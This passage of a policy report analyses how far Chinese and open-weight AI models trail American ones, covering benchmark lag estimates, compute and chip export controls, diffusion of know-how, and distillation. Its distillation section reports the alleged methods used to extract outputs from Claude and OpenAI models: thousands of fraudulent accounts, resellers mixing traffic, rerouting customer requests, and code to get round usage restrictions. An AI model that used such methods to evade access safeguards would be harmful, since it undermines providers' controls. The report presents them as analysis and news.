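The dates are right, but the repeated halving depends on SemiAnalysis's choice of models and tests. In the first row, an open model takes until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. By Epoch AI's measure, a Chinese model had already passed GPT-4, a much stronger model, two months earlier. In the second row, by Raschka's method, the original R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. In the third, SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 as the start of the era because users found it more reliable, but GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's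 tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-4 in the first row, Raschka's figure in the second and GPT-5.2 in the third, the lags are 14, 4.3 and six months, so the lag still falls after GPT-4 but doesn't halve again.

More frequent releases may explain part of the decline. The average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. If each release is a smaller step, the first model of an era is easier to match. A change in how long American companies withhold finished models is a less likely explanation. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, and estimate that Anthropic took 114 days to get from Mythos to the public release of Fable 5.

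The cycle account has more trouble explaining why the gap widened when it did in 2025. Chinese companies already had reasoning models by January, yet the level gap on the ECI more than doubled between July and September, before the release of the models that SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agent era. American laboratories may already have been gaining from training agents, since Anthropic had made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May. If so, the eras overlap, and their starting dates are too vague to predict when a gap will open.

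In this account, "closing the gap" also means only passing a particular American model, which may no longer be the best one. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, it was still about 6 ECI points behind the American frontier. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That description fits the record better than one in which the gap repeatedly disappears. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, since it scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests for agents. The firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. The software around Fable 5 partly explains the difference, as does the fact that developers can train a model for public benchmarks.

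### Published estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates by date. The estimates for cyber capability and for Epoch AI's furniture test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, apply only to those skills. The estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, except where the table names China.

| Date | Evaluator | What was compared | Lag in months |
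|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | China and the US, average backward lag on the ECI | 7 (range 4–14) |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | China's time to match GPT-4 on the ECI | 14 |
| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, Progress Index | 4.3 |
| May 2025 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match o1-preview, four reasoning-era tests | 8.5 |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cyber | 6–10 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average over ECI levels | About 3 |
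| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average over days, ECI | 4 (6 by a stricter rule) |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | China and the US, DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | China and the US, GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | China and the US, GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
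| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | China and the US, Kimi K3, Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | China and the US, Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3, Progress Index | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 3.1 |
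| 8 December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, cyber | 4–5 (from release dates) |

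## Computing power and chip export controls as a cause of the lag

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and the gap was even wider for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American export controls aim to keep Chinese companies short of computing power. How many months this adds to the lag depends on how a chip shortage delays their work.

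### How a shortage becomes a delay

Suppose a lab has a tenth as many chips as the leader. A training run that takes the leader three months would take this lab two and a half years, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. So the lab trains a smaller model or uses less data, and it reaches the leader's present level only once better methods and more chips make that feasible.

A shortage of chips also limits experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu, too, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying a rival's method is not enough. A laboratory with few chips tests fewer ideas and tests them at a small scale, where the results can mislead. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more compute in larger training runs, so a small test understates its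 value.

Serving customers also requires chips, so a company that is short of them has to choose between running its current models for revenue and training the next one.

A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 52 days after the American model it matched on one index. Moonshot must therefore either have started work before that model appeared or have needed only a short round of further training on a model it already had.

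### The size of the shortage

Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026, as reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). It put China's share at about 10 percent. China's share is 18 percent by number of chips, which implies that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

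These shares describe where chips are, and Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. The shares seem to come from an import database, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that combines customs records with domestic production figures. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, customs records count the chips there as Malaysian. A second dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, classifies chips by the owner's nationality and excludes smuggled chips. By that measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

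Frontier training also needs many chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### From a ratio of compute to a lag in months

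Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it treats a better method as if it were extra chips. A follower with 1/R of the leader's effective compute is where the leader was L years ago, where

G^L = R, so L = ln R / ln G.

Suppose that each year the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold and better methods triple what each operation achieves. G is then 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. With R equal to 10, the lag is ln 10 / ln 13.5 = 2.30/2.60 = 0.88 years, or about 11 months.

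Recent figures for hardware growth are lower. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's installed AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Neither figure is quite the right one to use, because the largest training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips if companies put more of their chips into a single run. The table keeps the threefold gain from better methods and varies the hardware growth rate. The last column uses the rough ratio between the American and Chinese shares of world compute.

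| Growth in hardware per year | G | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (assumed, largest training runs) | 13.5 | 10.6 months | 9.0 months |
| 3.3 (installed compute) | 9.9 | 12.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 2.5 (new chips sold) | 7.5 | 13.7 months | 11.6 months |

The threefold gain from better methods is the less certain of the two parts of G. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold gain per year. Using 2.5 instead of 3 would lengthen the lag from 12.1 months to 13.1.

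The formula assumes that R stays constant, that both sides have the same methods at the same time, and that equal effective compute produces equally good models. If R stays constant, so does the lag. Epoch AI guesses that China hasn't fallen further behind because the compute gap hasn't changed much.

All the calculated lags are longer than China's average lag of seven months from 2023 through 2025, and most estimates for 2026 are even shorter than seven months. By the same formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio R of between 3.2 and 4.6. If the true ratio is ten, Chinese companies are getting two to three times as much out of their compute as the formula predicts. Distillation could explain the difference, since Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Chips abroad that the ownership figures miss could also explain it.

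The tenfold ratio may also be the wrong one to use, because it compares budgets, and neither MiniMax nor Zhipu is China's richest AI developer. Comparing single models avoids that problem. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The ratio is still ten, yet R1 matched o1-preview in a little over four months. This comparison is also imperfect, because reasoning was a new method that gave an unusually large gain for little compute, so a follower who worked it out could advance further than its hardware would otherwise have allowed.

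The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so even large changes in compute have modest effects on it. Halving the follower's compute adds 3.2 months if G is 13.5 and 4.1 months if G is 7.5. A lag of 10.6 months would double only if the leader's compute advantage rose from tenfold to a hundredfold.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a follower can keep reaching old frontiers without reaching the current one. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i invested in training compute:

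p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The inner function, f_h, converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms do. Between 2017 and 2021, improvements in both cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy from over $1,000 to $5, which illustrates the access effect. The performance effect arises because f_a and f_h improve for the large investor too.

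The paper starts from the simplest case, in which budgets are constant, everyone gets each improvement at once, and developers can use only models they have trained themselves. It then relaxes each assumption. The constant-budget assumption matters most for the lag, because the largest investors have raised their spending fastest. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If a follower's budget grows more slowly than that, R rises and the lag grows by ln(annual growth factor of R)/ln G each year. For example, if G were 13.5 and R rose by half every year, the lag would lengthen by about two months a year.

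Unequal access to methods also favours the leader. Frontier companies once published their algorithms but now mostly keep them private, so a follower may have to rediscover them. This makes the short observed lag harder to explain, because the formula gives too long a lag even with equal access.

Performance ceilings, by contrast, narrow the gap between countries. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves the leader's results while everyone else catches up. The same thing may have happened with exam questions, on which Chinese models have matched American ones while staying behind on harder work. A compute shortage should therefore show up mainly on the hardest tests.

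### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. During the first Trump administration, the United States stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also prevented the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

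Nvidia responded with weaker chips designed to stay within the limits, such as the H800 and later the H20. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended the licence requirement for chipmaking tools to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

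The United States then tightened some controls and loosened others. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Tighter controls on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's official exports to China. In January 2026, however, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of a better chip, the H200.

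The rule of 19 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

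The threshold for "significant" compute is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). That is very little for frontier work. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would need about two years to repeat the original GPT-4's training.

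### Ways round the shortage

At least one leading Chinese company, Moonshot, has relied heavily on chips rented abroad. It rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a successor significantly larger than K3. After the November rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

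The rule may also affect suppliers beyond those it names. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Moonshot has rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

Smuggling is harder to measure. According to City Journal, which favours stricter controls, the hardware seized in a single operation is typically worth more than BIS's annual enforcement budget. It also cites the researchers Grunewald and Fist, who expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute. Big seizures prove that smuggling happens on a large scale, but they don't show how much of China's compute comes from it.

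ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes license conditions that include a cap on exported computing power at half of what American customers receive. If exporters used the whole allowance, licensed sales could bring R for new chips down to about two. China's share of roughly 10 percent of world compute suggests that actual sales have been far below the cap.

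Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted that Huawei had become China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, mainly because Nvidia's official exports had paused. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese chips took 41 percent of China's market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000 of its own.

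Those numbers look less impressive when converted into compute. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Huawei is on course to produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. David Feith, who argues for stricter controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output equals 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1 to 2 percent of the United States' 6.89 million. The figures differ partly because the first compares Huawei with Nvidia and the second compares it with all American production. On either measure, Huawei cannot replace what the controls withhold.

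The bottleneck is manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to expose each layer of a chip several times with older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Chan cites a plan to increase advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. World sales of AI compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 6.25-fold in two. A fivefold increase over two years would therefore lag behind world sales unless each wafer also yields more or better chips. If China achieved the increase in one year, the share of new world supply made in its factories would double.

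### Whether the controls lengthen the lag

The ECI record of the two countries starts in January 2023, three months after the first rules, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls began. China's lag has fallen since its peak in 2024, but this doesn't show that the controls failed. Chinese companies could still buy the H800 and H20 for part of the period the record covers and rent better chips abroad, so the record mostly reflects controls with large gaps.

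The most direct evidence of an effect comes from Moonshot. The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 might then not arrive until mid-2027. The sources are anonymous, and the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened.

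A longer interval would have a smaller effect on China's lag than on Moonshot's schedule. Suppose only Moonshot set China's best score, and each of its new models matched the American frontier of a fixed number of months earlier. The backward lag would then average that fixed number plus half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six to the peak. The actual effect would be smaller because other Chinese companies also release models, and Moonshot's own intermediate versions, such as Kimi K2.6 and K3.1 Pro, have cut the lag between major releases. It would be larger if the shortage also made each new model weaker relative to the frontier.

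Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence, because the company missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in the same month the new rule took effect. One of the people who spoke about the delay blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the compute rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Part of the shortage would exist even without export controls, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. That is about nine times Alibaba's annual figure, close to the tenfold gap in compute. The effects of money and controls are hard to separate, since Alibaba might invest more if it could buy the best chips. Moonshot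 had $150 million ready for chips in Indonesia, so access was evidently a tighter limit than money on that deal.

The main argument against the controls is that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories more inventive. A standard language model compares every piece of a text with every other, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's sparse attention skips most of those comparisons. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, says that Chinese algorithms have reduced the complexity of these calculations tenfold, and that having less compute led the laboratories to find them. A newer example is GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai released while GLM-5.5 was late. Z.ai says the model's new design can match models three or four times as large. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*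 also treats DeepSeek's success as a sign that technical adaptation can reduce the controls' effect.

But a tenfold saving in one calculation doesn't cut the whole cost of building a model tenfold. American companies can also adopt any method that Chinese companies publish, and if both sides use it, R stays the same. A new method helps a follower catch up only if the leader is slower to adopt it or gains less from it. Epoch AI doubts that leaders and followers differ much in these ways, and suspects that new methods may even favour companies with more compute.

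The argument that controls speed up China's chip industry is stronger, but it applies to a later period. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may accelerate domestic chipmaking in the medium and long term. Controls on chips give Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, but controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips it can make for them. For that reason, Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Selling China better chips while still withholding the tools would weaken its incentive to build a domestic industry, but would also make R smaller in the meantime.

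Anthropic argues that tighter limits on compute and distillation could secure a large American lead by 2028, and that looser ones would let China compete near the frontier. The claim agrees in direction with the formula, but Anthropic has a stake in the outcome because it competes with the companies that the controls would weaken.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much lag the controls cause. If Chinese companies would have had twice as much compute without the controls, the controls account for three to four months of lag. If they would have had three times as much, the controls account for five to six and a half months. A constant advantage from distillation or better engineering doesn't change these estimates, because it cancels out when the lag without controls is subtracted from the lag with them. No one has a reliable estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would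 have bought in a free market.

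## How know-how spreads: publication, open weights, people and distillation

Chinese laboratories trail American ones by fewer months than one would expect given their shortage of computing power. One likely reason is that they don't have to discover everything themselves. Know-how also reaches them through published research, downloadable models, researchers who change employers, the outputs of rival models and possibly theft.

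### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, presents case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta, which set out to copy GPT-3, published OPT-175B after 23 months and let researchers download the weights on request. Cottier counts OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3, although it was about 2 percent less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks.

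DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3 but kept it secret for a year. Outsiders learned of it about 18 months after GPT-3, and that is the fairer figure to compare with today's lags, which count only released models.

Cottier's estimates of what the two models cost, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, are:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
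| All computing, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Pilz, Heim and Brown give a figure of $4.6 million for GPT-3, which is well below the $12 million and just outside Cottier's interval. Much of the sevenfold fall in cost came from better hardware, since Meta's Nvidia A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used.

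Computing power was still the main obstacle for everyone else. Cottier estimates that in a typical project of this kind, it cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Expertise was the second obstacle, and money could partly replace it. With a computing budget of $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could have made more mistakes and still succeeded, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. These figures are rough, and many of Cottier's estimates span a factor of ten.

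China and South Korea had models of GPT-3's size within a year of its release. Huawei and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory presented PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters, in April 2021, and the Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion, a month later. Size is a poor guide to quality, however. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. PanGu-α trained on about 40 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion, so PanGu-α used about 15 percent as much compute.

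Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, was the first Chinese model to meet Cottier's definition of GPT-3-like, which requires at least 10²³ operations. It came out in autumn 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed in December. Both companies trained their models mainly on Chinese text, which makes them hard to compare with GPT-3. Cottier thinks that GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI published in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3. China therefore took between 16 and 26 months to match GPT-3, compared with 14 months for GPT-4.

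### Publication and the turn to secrecy

The GPT-3 paper's most valuable contribution was evidence that simply making a language model bigger worked so well. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, and Cottier concludes that they lacked only this insight. He estimates that without OpenAI's publications, it would have taken another six months (90 percent interval 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

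Technical details saved less time. Publishing all the settings of a training run saves an imitator about 8 percent of the compute. A lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, by about two months, but Meta by only two weeks. Details matter most to developers with few engineers, and those developers are rarely close to the frontier.

In 2022, Cottier was 70 percent confident that leading developers would publish less, and they soon did. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training compute and the makeup of its data. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's reasoning from users.

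Despite that secrecy, DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile: once one laboratory shows that something can be done, others work on doing it too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little information about it was public. Even if a company keeps its method secret, selling a product reveals that the method exists, and the company can hide that only by delaying the announcement. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's by nine, and Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models.

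Chinese laboratories now publish more about their methods than their American rivals do. Interconnects can list the training stages of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 from the laboratories' papers. GLM-5 went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work and general use. American laboratories can read these papers too, so publication probably does more to keep Chinese laboratories level with each other than to bring them closer to the frontier. If Chinese laboratories also became secretive, their smaller domestic rivals would lose the most.

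### Open weights as a starting point

Downloading a model takes a day or less and lets its new owner skip the most expensive part of development. It quickly became the main way to get a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that after May 2022 more organisations and researchers had the weights of OPT-175B than had built a similar model themselves.

A developer that builds on an open model starts as far behind the frontier as that model is. Open weights therefore help latecomers catch up with developers just behind the frontier much more than they help those developers reach it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies took only about six months to get close to the best open models, and that some of them had started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success. He doesn't distinguish between what they gained from downloaded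 weights and what they learned from DeepSeek's papers.

Western companies use this channel too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* discusses Inkling, a Western model whose developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi, but the terms of GPT and Claude forbid the same use of their outputs. This legal difference is real, although Sequoia invests in AI companies and so has an interest in cheap models to build on.

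Only the developers can close the open-weights channel, and their release policies change. According to Epoch AI, Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Weights that are already public become less useful as the frontier advances.

### Researchers who move

"Algorithmic secrets" are the unpublished ideas and practical knowledge that go into training a model. Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that such a secret may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often carry these secrets in their heads from one employer or country to another. The secrets can therefore spread as fast as someone can change jobs. A few people may be enough to spread this know-how, since the core team behind OPT-175B had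 only 11.

Some of the people who lead Chinese AI trained in the United States. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Facebook. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied entirely in China, so American training is evidently not required.

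The movement of researchers has probably favoured the United States. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the American laboratories pay about twice as much after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI infers from this that the best-funded laboratories probably have the best people, so superior talent is unlikely to explain how Chinese companies keep up.

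Governments have few good ways to stop know-how from spreading when researchers move. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Stricter American visa rules would stop some researchers from learning American methods and taking them home, but would also keep many in China who would otherwise have settled permanently in the United States. No study has estimated by how many months either effect would change the lag.

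### What a stronger model's outputs teach

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible answer. Customers of a closed model don't see those probabilities, so a rival has to collect the teacher's written answers and train its own model to predict them.

The teacher model's answers can show the student how to lay out a long chain of reasoning, when to use a tool or how to recover from a programming error. The teacher can also grade the student's work or write new exercises for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives examples of all of these from traffic that the company attributes to Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria.

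Pure imitation cannot produce a student that is better than its teacher. Let p be the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer and q the student's. Training reduces the student's average error, which is

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first term on the right depends only on the teacher, so training the student can reduce only the second, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A perfectly trained student would therefore copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. In practice, students usually fall short of the teacher. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1.

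A student model can outperform its teacher if the developer adds information from elsewhere, such as a check on the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in 40 percent of its attempts. The probability that at least one of five attempts is right is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. If the developer supplies a program to check the answers and discards the wrong ones, a student trained on the rest may solve the problem more often than the teacher does. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

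Distillation also cannot begin until the follower has access to the teacher model, but it can begin quickly after that. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during an alleged MiniMax distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Most of the remaining delay is the time needed to train and test the student model.

### The charges against Chinese laboratories

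On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made the year's first detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. According to Anthropic, the laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. OpenAI made similar accusations. A disclosure quoted by Just Security describes DeepSeek employees writing code to collect the outputs of American models and get round OpenAI's restrictions.

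The largest figure came in September. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the alleged volumes are:

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
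|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

For comparison, Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train its open model Olmo 3. Some of the exchanges may not have become training data. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists secretly rerouting customers' requests to Claude among the alleged methods, which serves the customer as well as giving the laboratory a transcript.

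In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026) accused six companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of those companies' AI development.

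The dates in the agencies' case against DeepSeek are inconsistent. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, a month after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used these three models for later versions of R1 and V3, but distilling them cannot explain how the original R1 came so close to the frontier.

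None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Osmonbekov reported that China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific self-reliance.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. Outside experts objected that the US government had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

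Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 first appeared in June, about five weeks before Kimi K3. Five weeks is far too short to train a model of Kimi K3's size from scratch, but it may be long enough to add Fable 5's answers to the last stage of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos class of models. So Moonshot may well have used some Fable 5 outputs, but most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from earlier work.

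### How much distillation explains

Analysts agree that Chinese companies distil American models but disagree about how much it helps. Toner sees strong evidence of this but thinks it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. Lambert doesn't consider it a crucial factor and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

The main reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that this stage produces the largest gains, and that another model's answers are of little use in it because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Distilled examples mainly help the student begin solving enough problems to learn from. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can learn to reason without any starting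 examples, though less efficiently. Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay domestic experts to write examples, as American companies already do, but that distillation is much cheaper.

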